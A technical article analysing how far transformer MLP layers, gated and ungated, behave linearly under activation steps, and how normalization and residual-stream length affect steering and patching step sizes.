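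*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with nearly the same assumptions. Its input weights are random, its output weights are +1 or −1 at random, and the inputs are scaled so that pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1. A fixed step δ then shifts the pre-activations by amounts whose standard deviation equals the relative step size ‖δ‖/‖x‖. With GELU neurons, the formula above gives a 10% ratio when the step is about 15% as long as the MLP's input.

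They show that such a network is "essentially linear" for steps much shorter than the input. For smooth activation functions, this holds with high probability as long as the width grows more slowly than exponentially with the input's dimension. They use the result to explain why one short step along the gradient can flip the sign of the network's output.

### When training aligns the neurons

Training sets the weights jointly, so their signs need not be random. The second-order term is especially sensitive to any pattern in these signs because squaring removes the sign of each neuron's shift. Neurons near zero all have positive curvature, so the signs of their errors depend only on their output weights. If 1,000 such neurons have the same positive output weight, and half move up while the other half move down by the same amount, their linear contributions cancel but their second-order errors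 all add up.

Two neurons are enough to produce both extremes. Suppose that one has pre-activation z and the other −z. GELU and SiLU each equal z/2 plus a part that is the same for z and −z, so subtracting one neuron's output from the other's gives

g(z) − g(−z) = z

The pair is exactly linear for steps of any size, although both neurons are curved. If the output weights have the same sign instead, the z/2 parts cancel and only the curved part remains. For GELU, a step from z = 0 to z = 1 raises the sum of the two activations by 0.68, while the linear approximation predicts no change.

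The random-sign formula therefore gives only a baseline, and a trained MLP can be more or less linear than that. The plateaus found in GPT-2-style models, where moving an activation some distance barely changes the output, may be a sign of learned structure. In *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks eliminated the plateaus, but they could still emerge when the outputs of the attention blocks did not vary. They also appeared in a model without LayerNorm, so normalization alone doesn't explain them.

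### Why direction matters as much as length

Two input steps of equal length can change the pre-activations by very different amounts. A step along one neuron's input weights may change that neuron's pre-activation a lot, while a step perpendicular to every neuron's input weights changes none of the pre-activations.

For a given total shift ‖W_in δ‖, the error of the linear approximation depends on how the shift is distributed across neurons. Suppose ‖W_in δ‖ is 4, all affected GELU neurons start at zero, and their output weights have random signs. Moving four neurons by 2 each gives a typical error of 95% of the linear prediction, while moving 10,000 neurons by 0.04 each gives an error of only 3%. The linear prediction has the same typical size in both cases because it depends on the sum of the squared shifts. The second-order term depends on the sum of their fourth powers, which is much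 larger when the shift is concentrated in a few neurons.

Replacing √3 with √κ in the random-sign formula accounts for this. Here κ is the kurtosis of the shifts, which is the mean of dᵢ⁴ divided by the square of the mean of dᵢ². If all neurons shift by the same amount, κ is 1, and for normally distributed shifts it is 3. If only four neurons out of 10,000 shift, all by the same amount, κ is 2,500. The ratio is then 50 times as large as when all neurons shift equally at the same value of s.

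A random direction usually spreads the shifts over many neurons, but a direction with a clear meaning may concentrate them in a few. For example, a patch that adds a comma could move the comma-detecting neuron described earlier far more than most others. Curvature measured along random directions can then be a poor guide to the error of the patch.

Bubeck and colleagues find a similar contrast in their random network. Along a fixed direction, the output's curvature is typically of order 1/d, where d is the input dimension. Their bound for the most curved direction is of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, 1/√d is 64 times 1/d.

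In trained models, the size of the response also depends on the direction of the perturbation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) perturbs the residual stream of GPT-2 small along directions found by sparse autoencoders. These directions changed the model's output more or less than a random baseline did, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once, with fewer features giving larger effects. The experiment measures how strongly the whole model responds rather than how linear a single MLP is, but both affect the relative error.

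### What happens at very large steps

The second-order estimate of the error keeps growing with the step, but the true relative error levels off. As t grows, every neuron that the direction u moves up ends on the part of GELU or SiLU with a slope of 1, and every neuron that it moves down ends on the flat part at zero. If nothing normalizes the input, the change in output per unit of step length approaches

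W_out max(0, W_in u)

where the maximum applies to each entry. This limit depends on the direction but not on the starting point x. The linear prediction also grows in proportion to t, at a rate of Ju, so the relative error approaches a constant:

‖W_out max(0, W_in u) − Ju‖ / ‖Ju‖

In the three-neuron example, A and C end up open and B ends up closed as the step grows. The output then rises by 2 per unit of step, while the linear approximation predicts 1.573, so the error approaches 27% of the predicted change. If B's output weight is changed to +1, the predicted rate is −0.597, but the true rate is still 2 because B's weight no longer matters once B has closed. The prediction then has the wrong sign, and the error approaches 435% of the predicted change.

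Under the random-sign assumption, the typical limits for a wide MLP are 100%, 171% and 160% for the three GELU distributions in the earlier table, in the same order. The linear prediction therefore doesn't become useful again when the relative error levels off, because the error is typically at least as large as the prediction. At s = 3, the second-order ratio for the mean-zero case is already about 200%, twice the limit for that case.

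*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the outputs of trained ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer quickly become linear along any direction from the origin once the input is outside the range of the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output kept growing along both u and −u. A single GELU neuron grows in one direction and goes to zero in the other, but the network's output grows in both because a step along u activates some neurons and a step along −u activates others.

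The relative error levels off only because each neuron's output grows no faster than its input. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes ReLU MLPs as piecewise linear and gated MLPs as piecewise quadratic. A gated MLP's output can therefore grow with the square of the step size along most directions, so its relative error can keep growing.

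## Why gated MLPs add a second source of error

In an ungated MLP, the linear prediction fails only because the activation function is nonlinear. Most current open models use gated MLPs, which also multiply two signals that both depend on the input. The product of two changing quantities isn't linear even if each one changes linearly, so gating adds an error that would remain if the activation function were linear.

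### How a gated MLP works

A gated MLP computes

m(x) = W_down[SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux]

The matrices G and U project the normalized input x up to the hidden layer, giving each hidden unit two pre-activations, a gate input a from G and a linear input b from U. The unit's value is SiLU(a)·b, and W_down projects these values back down. This design is called SwiGLU, and GeGLU uses GELU instead of SiLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU.

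*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced SwiGLU and GeGLU and compared them with ungated MLPs in transformers with equal parameter counts and compute. Log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.683 with ungated SiLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. A "bilinear" layer, which multiplies the two signals without an activation function, reached 1.648, so multiplication alone gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU.

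Shazeer offered no explanation for these gains and credited "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* proposes that gated units do better because they can match a function's curvature as well as its slope. In its experiments fitting a function of one variable, doubling the hidden units cut error about eightfold for a gated MLP and about fourfold for a ReLU MLP. If this explanation is right, the quadratic behaviour that makes gated MLPs hard to linearize is also part of why they work well.

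### The cross term

A step δ shifts a unit's gate input by Δa and its linear input by Δb. Expanding the unit's value to second order gives

SiLU(a + Δa)(b + Δb) ≈ SiLU(a)b + [SiLU′(a)bΔa + SiLU(a)Δb] + [½SiLU″(a)bΔa² + SiLU′(a)ΔaΔb]

The first bracket is the linear prediction and the second is the second-order term. For the whole MLP, these become

J = W_down[diag(SiLU′(Gx) ⊙ Ux)G + diag(SiLU(Gx))U]

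second-order term = W_down[½SiLU″(Gx) ⊙ Ux ⊙ (Gδ)² + SiLU′(Gx) ⊙ (Gδ) ⊙ (Uδ)]

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) derives the same two-part Jacobian to study how transformers amplify small perturbations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) derives the corresponding Hessian and uses it to recover a gated MLP's weights from its outputs.

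The SiLU″ term is an ungated neuron's curvature error multiplied by the linear input b. A negative b flips the sign of this error, so the output weights alone no longer determine whether the errors of two units near zero reinforce or cancel.

The other part, the cross term SiLU′(Gx) ⊙ (Gδ) ⊙ (Uδ), depends on the activation's slope instead of its curvature. It is small when the gate is firmly closed, because the slope there is close to zero, and it is zero when the step leaves either of the unit's two inputs unchanged.

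The Hessian that Shi and Fu derive has no term in (Uδ)², so a unit whose gate input stays fixed responds exactly in proportion to a step of any length. This rarely makes a whole MLP linear, because the hidden layer is wider than the input and almost any step changes some of the gate inputs.

### One unit in numbers

Suppose a unit has a gate input of 0 and a linear input of 1, and a step raises both by 0.2. The unit's value rises from 0 to 0.132, while the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.100. The gap of 0.032 has three parts:

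| Source of error | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU curvature | ½ × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2² | 0.010 |
| Cross term | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Higher-order terms | remainder | 0.002 |

The gated neuron's error is 32% of the linear prediction, compared with 10% for an ungated SiLU neuron that starts at zero and moves by the same amount.

The cross term can also offset the curvature. If the linear input falls by 0.1 while the gate input still rises by 0.2, the two second-order parts are +0.010 and −0.010, so they cancel and the total error is only 1%.

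Gating makes the biggest difference when the gate is open. An ungated SiLU neuron at 5 is almost perfectly linear, with an error of 0.8% for a step of +1. For a gated unit with a gate input of 5 and a linear input of 1, raising both by 1 gives an error of 17%. SiLU(a) is close to a in this range, so the unit's value is roughly the product ab, and the relative error is about

1 / |a/Δa + b/Δb|

The error depends on how much each input to the product changes as a fraction of its starting value. If both rise by 10%, the product rises by 21% but the linear approximation gives 20%, so the error is 5% of the predicted change. If one rises by 10% and the other falls by 10%, the predicted change is zero but the product falls by 1%, so the relative error is undefined.

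We can extend the random-sign estimate for ungated MLPs to a whole gated MLP. Suppose the gate and linear inputs follow standard normal distributions, and the step shifts each by independent, normally distributed amounts of typical size s. The second-order term is then about 0.81s times the linear prediction, compared with 0.53s for an ungated SiLU MLP. The ratio reaches 10% at a typical shift of 0.12 with gating and 0.19 without it. The cross term makes up 78% of the gated MLP's mean-square second-order term. Real gate inputs are mostly negative, so these figures are only a rough baseline.

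### Bilinear layers, where the second-order expansion is exact

Without the activation function, the MLP is m(x) = W_down[(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)]. Multiplying out the product gives

m(x + δ) = m(x) + Jδ + m(δ)

There are no higher-order terms. The gap between the true change and the linear prediction is m(δ), the layer's output when its input is the step δ alone. This gap is the same at every starting point x, so only the linear prediction Jδ depends on x.

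If δ = tr, where r is a direction of length 1, the gap grows with t² and the linear prediction with t. For a tolerance ε, the linear range is exactly

t = ε‖Jr‖ / ‖m(r)‖

The distance an input can move before the error exceeds the tolerance is the same for r and −r, and it doubles when the tolerance doubles. For an ungated GELU or SiLU MLP, the similar quadratic formula gives only an estimate of this distance.

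Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this structure to interpret a layer directly from its weights. For any output direction, they write the output as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric "interaction matrix". Splitting Q into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ turns the output into a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

If an input has projection c onto an eigenvector and a step changes that projection by Δ, the relative error for that eigenvector's term is |Δ/2c|. The linear approximation therefore holds for larger steps when the input's projection onto the eigenvector is large. When c is zero, the approximation predicts no change for a step of any size. Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues in image classifiers were large enough to matter, so most of the nonlinearity was in a few directions.

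They also trained a language model with bilinear layers and found a small negation circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after a word such as "not". This computation depends on two features at once. The Jacobian at an input with neither feature includes each feature's separate effect but misses the interaction that appears when a step adds both.

Bilinear layers are rare in practice, although Pearce and colleagues found that these layers reached equal loss for the same training time and only slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* also derives its least-squares quadratic fits for gated MLPs with activation functions, but those fits are only approximate.

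### Why a frozen-gate map is not a Jacobian

Doubling the input to a bilinear layer m quadruples its output, so its Jacobian J at x satisfies Jx = 2m(x). The linear approximation therefore predicts that removing the whole input, a step of −x, lowers the output by 2m(x), which is twice the true decrease of m(x).

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to find which neurons matter for a model's behaviour. They hold the sigmoid factor in SiLU constant, which makes each gated MLP bilinear, and then halve the gradient through the multiplication. Without this "half rule", attribution scores would double at every gated MLP along a path. The halved gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing the bilinear version's whole input, but it predicts only half the change caused by a very small step.

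*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, whose "detached" Jacobian reproduces a model's output at one input, instead holds the whole gate signal constant. For one MLP, the resulting matrix is

F = W_down diag(SiLU(Gx))U

Multiplying F by x gives m(x) exactly, since the product is the MLP's formula written as a matrix times x. Holding the normalization factors and attention weights constant as well extends the method to a whole model. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit ones. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as we would expect from rounding.

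This accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far the input can move. F is only one of the two parts of the Jacobian, and it leaves out how the gates respond to a step. In the one-unit example, the gate signal SiLU(0) is zero, so the frozen map correctly gives an output of zero at the starting point. But it also predicts no change when both inputs rise by 0.2, while the Jacobian predicts a change of 0.100 and the true change is 0.132.

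Golden expects the detached Jacobian to be extremely different even at inputs close to the one where it was computed. Golden also found that the ordinary Jacobian doesn't reproduce the model's output. But the ordinary Jacobian predicts changes in the output rather than the output itself, so this result isn't evidence against using it for small steps.

### Why the error keeps growing with the step

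Because SiLU is nearly straight for large positive inputs, a unit whose gate opens during a long step behaves more and more like a bilinear unit. As t grows along a direction r, and if nothing normalizes the input, the change in the MLP's output divided by t² approaches

W_down[max(0, Gr) ⊙ Ur]

The linear prediction grows only linearly with t, so the relative error grows roughly in proportion to t unless this limit is zero. In an ungated MLP, the relative error levels off.

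The table continues the one-unit example, with the gate input starting at 0, the linear input starting at 1, and both rising by the same amount. The last column gives the linear approximation's error for an ungated SiLU neuron whose input starts at 0.

| Shift | True change | Linear prediction | Gated error | After second-order correction | Ungated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 32% | 2% | 10% |
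| 1 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 192% | 42% | 46% |
| 3 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 662% | 212% | 91% |
| 10 | 110 | 5 | 2,100% | 600% | 100% |

The second-order correction remains useful for long steps in this direction because it also grows with the square of the step, but it fails when the gate closes. If both inputs fall by 3, the correction raises the error from 119% to 331%.

The random-sign model gives a similar contrast for a whole MLP. At a typical shift of s = 10, the error is about eight times as large as the linear prediction in a gated MLP and about as large as the prediction in an ungated one.

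The quadratic growth depends on the gate signal having no upper limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests MemGLU, an alternative whose gate signal rises to a peak and then falls back to zero. Because this gate is bounded, the output can grow at most linearly with the step size. MemGLU and SwiGLU models had closely matched training curves at the scales tested, so unbounded gates may not be essential to performance.

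In a standard transformer, normalization bounds the length of the MLP's input, as Jaca and colleagues note, so the error can't grow indefinitely. But some normalized inputs do reach the quadratic range. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, study tokens for which a few entries of the residual stream become orders of magnitude larger than usual. In Llama 2 7B, they trace these values to an MLP near the start of the model, where SiLU leaves the gate inputs of such tokens almost unchanged. The MLP then acts as a nearly bilinear layer, and each of the extreme output entries is approximately

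λ(v·x)²

where λ is one very large eigenvalue and v is its eigenvector. Suppose that a patch halves the projection v·x while the gates stay open. The linear approximation predicts that the entry will fall to zero, but a quarter of its value remains.

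## How normalization before the MLP changes the usable step size

The calculations so far applied the step directly to the MLP's normalized input, but researchers usually add it to the residual stream. The step then passes through RMSNorm or LayerNorm before it reaches the MLP. Normalization rescales the step, adds its own linearization error and limits how far the MLP's input can move.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

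Let x now be the residual stream at one token position before normalization, with d entries and direction x̂ = x/‖x‖. Without its learned weights, RMSNorm outputs √d·x̂, which always has length √d (64 when d = 4,096).

A step δ changes both the vector x and the length that RMSNorm divides by. The length changes by about x̂·δ, and the quotient rule then gives the Jacobian

(√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the step parallel to x, and the factor in front rescales what remains. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) gives the exact version, which includes the learned weights and the small constant that prevents division by zero.

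Because of normalization, a step of any length along x has no effect on the MLP's input unless it reverses x. A step of −2x flips the sign of every entry, but the linear approximation still predicts no change.

The Jacobian also shrinks as the norm of the residual stream grows, so the same step has less effect. If ‖x‖ doubles, the predicted effect of a perpendicular step halves.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then rescales the result, as Jaca and colleagues note. Adding the same number to every entry therefore doesn't change the output, and the relevant lengths are those of the mean-centred vectors.

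The length of the stream still matters further on, because later sublayers add their outputs to the unnormalized vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares ordinary additive steering with a version that reaches the same direction but keeps the original length. Both give the next sublayer the same normalized input, but for large changes of direction, keeping the original length sometimes made the model much worse at predicting text.

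Direction seems to affect a model's output far more than length does. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) intervenes on the residual stream at an early layer in each of ten models, excluding a few directions closely tied to the next-token prediction. Scrambling the direction of the remaining part while keeping its length changed the next-token distribution about 60 times as much as halving its length did (a KL divergence of 2.8 nats against 0.047).

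### A step perpendicular to the stream

Suppose that δ is perpendicular to x and r times as long. The new vector has length ‖x‖√(1 + r²), so in units of √d, the normalized input moves by r/√(1 + r²) along the step. The linear prediction is r. The relative error in this component is

1 − 1/√(1 + r²)

The linear approximation also omits the shrinking of the original component from 1 to 1/√(1 + r²), which happens because normalization divides by a greater length. With both effects included, the error of the whole normalized vector is (√(1 + r²) − 1)/r.

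| Relative step size r | True movement along the step | Error along the step | Original component left | Error of the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 11% | 89% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 29% | 71% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.949 | 68% | 32% | 72% |

For a short step r times as long as the residual stream vector, the error along the step is about r²/2, and the error of the whole vector is about r/2. With a 10% tolerance, the linear range is r = 0.48 if we measure only the error along the step, and r = 0.20 if we measure the error of the whole vector.

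Real steps are rarely exactly perpendicular. If a step also shortens the residual stream vector x, normalization amplifies the perpendicular part instead of damping it. For example, if a patch removes half of x and adds a perpendicular part half as long as x, the perpendicular component of the normalized input is 41% larger than the linear approximation predicts. If the patch adds half of x instead, with the same perpendicular part, the component is 37% smaller than predicted.

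*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this saturation in Qwen3-1.7B, at the final RMSNorm before the output layer. The experiment pushed the residual stream along a direction associated with refusing to answer and measured the cosine between the stream and that direction. The cosine averaged about 0.17 before the push. Steps of 0.31, 0.92 and 1.84 times the stream's length raised it to 0.43, 0.74 and 0.90. The longest step was six times the shortest but raised the cosine less than three times as much.

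### From residual-stream steps to pre-activation shifts

Let w be a neuron's input weights, multiplied entry by entry by RMSNorm's learned weights, and let ŝ be the direction of the step. Without a bias, the neuron's pre-activation is z = √d(w·x̂). After a perpendicular step of relative size r, it becomes

z_new = (z + r√d(w·ŝ)) / √(1 + r²)

The linear prediction for the shift is r√d(w·ŝ).

For example, suppose d = 4,096, the residual stream has length 10, the step has length 2 and a neuron's weight vector w has length 1. The relative step size is 0.2. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, so the predicted shift in a typical neuron's pre-activation is 0.2 × 64 × 1/64 = 0.2. For a neuron whose weights have a cosine of 0.25 with the step, the predicted shift is 3.2. If its pre-activation starts at −3, where GELU's output is almost zero, it ends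 at 0.2, in the middle of GELU's curved region.

If the residual stream has a norm of 100 instead, the same step has a relative size of 0.02. The typical neuron's pre-activation then shifts by 0.02, and the aligned neuron's rises only from −3 to −2.68, so that neuron stays inactive.

With weights of this length, the typical shift along a random direction equals the relative step size. The random-sign estimates reached a 10% error at shifts of 0.1 to 0.2, which therefore correspond to steps 10% to 20% as long as the residual stream. At these step sizes, normalization alone causes a 5% to 10% error in the MLP's input, so both sources of error matter.

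The conversion differs between layers because the neurons' weight vectors have different lengths and RMSNorm has different learned weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that normalization weakened steering at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors trained for layer 24 worked less well than those for layer 25, but inserting the vector just after layer 25's input normalization largely closed the gap. Either RMSNorm's learned weights or its division by the stream's length could cause such a loss.

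### Why the MLP's output stops changing

As a step along a direction v grows, x contributes less to the sum, and the normalized input approaches the normalized form of v alone. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that the outputs of all later blocks therefore stay bounded however large the step becomes, and use this to derive the limits of the next-token probabilities. The MLP's output approaches a constant that depends on v but not on the prompt, while the linear prediction keeps growing in proportion to the step.

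The linear and quadratic growth described earlier for ungated and gated MLPs needs an input that keeps growing, which normalization prevents. The bilinear layer shows how the growth disappears. Let n be the normalized input at the start, and let δ′ = √d·δ/‖x‖ be the linear prediction for its change. For a perpendicular step, the layer's output is exactly

[m(n) + Jδ′ + m(δ′)] / (1 + r²)

where J is the layer's Jacobian at n. The term m(δ′) grows with r², but so does the denominator. For an ungated ReLU MLP without biases, both the numerator and the denominator grow in proportion to r.

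The next table is for the earlier gated SiLU unit, with a gate input of 0 and a linear input of 1. Both inputs are assumed to have a predicted shift of 4r, which corresponds to weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 1/16 to the step.

| Relative step size r | Linear prediction | True change without normalization | True change with normalization | Error with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
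| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 173% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 369% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 110 | 14.8 | 196% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,056 | 15.9 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 50 | 10,100 | 15.8 | 68% |

For short steps, normalization barely matters, and gating makes the linear prediction too low. For very long steps, the prediction is too high because the true change levels off near 15.7. These errors cancel at intermediate steps, so the prediction is almost perfect at r = 8 even though the linear range ends at a much smaller r.

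If the linear prediction isn't zero, the error approaches 100% of it as r grows further, for both gated and ungated MLPs. The ratio of the error to the true change grows without limit.

Plateaus also appeared in a model without LayerNorm, so normalization is not the only thing that can make an output stop changing as the step grows. OLMo 2 normalizes only the MLP's output, so the hidden values can keep growing with the step, but the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream has a limited length.

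### How long the residual stream is

The norm of the residual stream varies widely between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, averaged it over all prompt tokens at the layer they steered. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured it at the last prompt token. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives figures for three neighbouring layers of a vision-language model, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives one for Llama 3.1 8B.

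| Model | Layer | Mean length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 1,577 | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 (last) | 1,640 | *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* |
| Qwen vision-language model | 22 to 24 | about 244 to 391 | *FearCaut-Qwen* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 326 | *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 772 | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen |
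| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 (last) | 39 | *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 35 | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen |
| Llama 3.1 8B | steered layer | 10.45 | *Your LLM, Your Style* |

A step of length 10 is almost as long as the stream in the last row, but only 0.6% as long as the stream in Qwen3-1.7B.

The stream usually gets longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that it grew by a factor of 4.4 over the analysed layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 1.5 in Gemma 2 2B. In the Qwen model, a step half as long as the stream at the last of these layers would be 2.2 times as long as the stream at the first. If the step is perpendicular to the stream, linearizing normalization gives an error along the step of 11% at the later layer and 59% at the earlier one. In Gemma 2 2B, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large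 coefficients reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when applied at early layers, while later layers generally did better.

The steering vector may also lengthen with depth, which partly offsets this effect. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the mean-difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, about a seventh of the stream's length, so a coefficient of 1 gives a relative step size of roughly 0.14. With a unit vector, a fixed coefficient gives a smaller relative step as the stream grows.

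Vector length also depends on token position. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at 310 times the usual length, at layer 2. One such token in a 100-token prompt raises the average length about fourfold, so a step of a quarter of the average is about as long as an ordinary token's vector. The two Gemma figures in the table come from adjacent layers, and much of the gap between them is probably due to averaging over different tokens.

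A single length per layer works much better if researchers look only at the last token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured eight models on questions with right and wrong answers. In the later layers, the standard deviation of the length was at most 15% of its mean.

### Coefficients as a fraction of the activation's length

Researchers conventionally report steering coefficients in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which uses a fraction of the residual stream's length instead. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports both. The relative strength there is

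η = ‖αv‖ / (mean length of the unsteered stream at that layer)

This is the relative step size, with an average length in the denominator. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also scales its vectors to a multiple of an average length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses each token's own length and tests fractions from 0 to 1, so at each fraction every token gets the same relative step size.

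Dividing step length by the length of the residual stream can reverse the order of raw coefficients. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* multiplied unit vectors by coefficients of up to 3,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 in Gemma 2 2B and 300 in Llama 3.2 3B. The largest steps were about 1.8, 25 and 8 times as long as the stream, respectively. Llama's largest coefficient was a tenth of Qwen's, but its relative step size was about four times as large. Every Llama step was at least as long as the stream, so the experiment didn't test how that model responds to small steps.

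Some researchers instead measure step size in units of the typical difference between two groups of activations. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), this difference had a median length of 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 667 in Gemma-3-4B. A step size that steered the Qwen model changed 13 of 1,624 answers in the Gemma model, compared with 12 for a random direction. Rescaling the step to 0.55 times the Gemma model's typical difference changed 118 answers.

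A step can be measured against naturally occurring differences or as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector, which shows how much normalization will distort the step. *FearCaut-Qwen* used the first measure because a step as long as the stream vector would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in its data.

Giving a step's size as a fraction of the average length can still mislead if the average comes from the wrong tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report an average length of 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B over prompts, but the average over text the model generated was only about 840. A step with a coefficient of 1,000 on a vector of length 1 is therefore 0.63 times the average length in the prompts and 1.2 times the average in the generated text. For a perpendicular step, the error from normalization along the step is 15% at the prompt average and 36% at the generated-text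 average.

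## What measurements of real layers show as the step grows

The estimates so far depend on assumptions about weights, pre-activations and steps that trained models may not satisfy. Measuring the error in a real layer avoids these assumptions. Few published measurements show how the error changes with step size for an MLP alone. Most cover a whole layer, including attention and normalization, or measure a step's effect on the model's output, so they provide only indirect evidence about the MLP.

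### How to measure a linear range

A measurement starts with an MLP and an input x from real text. The experimenter chooses a direction u of length 1 and computes Ju, the Jacobian times that direction. Automatic differentiation gives this product in one extra pass, without the full matrix. The linear prediction for a step of length t is t·Ju, so one product serves for every step length. The experimenter then runs the MLP at x + tu for many values of t, perhaps from 1% to 200% of the length of x, and plots

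error(t) = ‖m(x + tu) − m(x) − tJu‖ / ‖tJu‖

The linear range ends where this curve first reaches the tolerance. The sweep has to cover −u as well as u, since the range can differ between the two directions.

The curve shows the error of the MLP alone if the step is added after normalization. If the step is added to the residual stream, the curve also includes the error from normalization.

Short steps provide a check on the measurement. With a smooth activation function, the linear approximation's error at short steps comes mostly from the second-order term, so halving the step should halve the relative error. If the relative error stops shrinking, rounding is the likely cause. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds each number by up to 0.4%. When a step changes the output by only 1%, rounding can make up much of the measured error, so the test needs 32-bit numbers.

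Each combination of input, layer and direction gives its own error curve. The average error is a poor summary of these curves because a single near-zero linear prediction can produce an error of thousands of percent. The median is more stable, and the 90th percentile shows how large the error gets on harder inputs.

### Which directions to test

A step in a random direction across the full residual stream tests the response to unstructured noise. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the stream has dimensions. In layers 4 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues found that 500 to 800 directions explain 80% of the variance in what a layer adds to the stream. On average, a random direction has only 12% to 20% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so it mostly tests changes that rarely occur in the model.

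In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that purely random directions changed GPT-2 small's output much less than random directions with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The matched directions are a fairer baseline for testing any claim that a meaningful direction is special.

A step from one real activation to another has a natural length as well as a direction. It ends at an activation that the model produces on real text, so it is the right test for activation patching. In Heimersheim's experiment, steps towards another real activation changed the output sooner than matched random steps did. According to a later note on the work, this result is less certain because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found baseline effects that may explain much of the difference.

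A steering direction is a mean over many pairs of prompts, so it averages out whatever is particular to one pair. It has no natural end point, so a test of steering should include the coefficients people use, even those that move the activation outside the range the model produces on text.

How strongly the output responds to a step in a given direction doesn't determine how far the response stays linear. A sensitive direction can have a longer linear range than an insensitive one if the output keeps changing at the same rate over a larger step.

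### How a layer responds to the one before it

Patrawala and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They took the vector a that one layer adds to the residual stream, added αa to the next layer's input, and compared the resulting change in that layer's contribution with the Jacobian's prediction. They tested 46 randomly selected Jacobians, with α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They call the Jacobian a good approximation over this range and report an error of around 5% for |α| below 0.1.

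The smallest non-zero steps on the grid are ±0.1, so the 5% figure probably describes the error near those points. Dividing by the true change makes little difference at this size. If the second-order term causes most of the error, the error should grow roughly in proportion to the step, to about 25% at α = 0.5. A 25% error may not matter for finding which directions a layer responds to, but it does matter for predicting the size of the response.

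The coefficient α is a fraction of the preceding layer's contribution, so it isn't the relative step size. If that contribution were a fifth as long as the residual stream, α = 0.1 would give a relative step size of 0.02. The random-sign model gives an error of about 2% for a gated MLP at that step size. The real layer, which includes attention and normalization, would then be somewhat less linear than the random-sign model predicts.

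The measurement uses only one direction per input, and the next layer responds to that direction unusually strongly, which keeps the relative error down.

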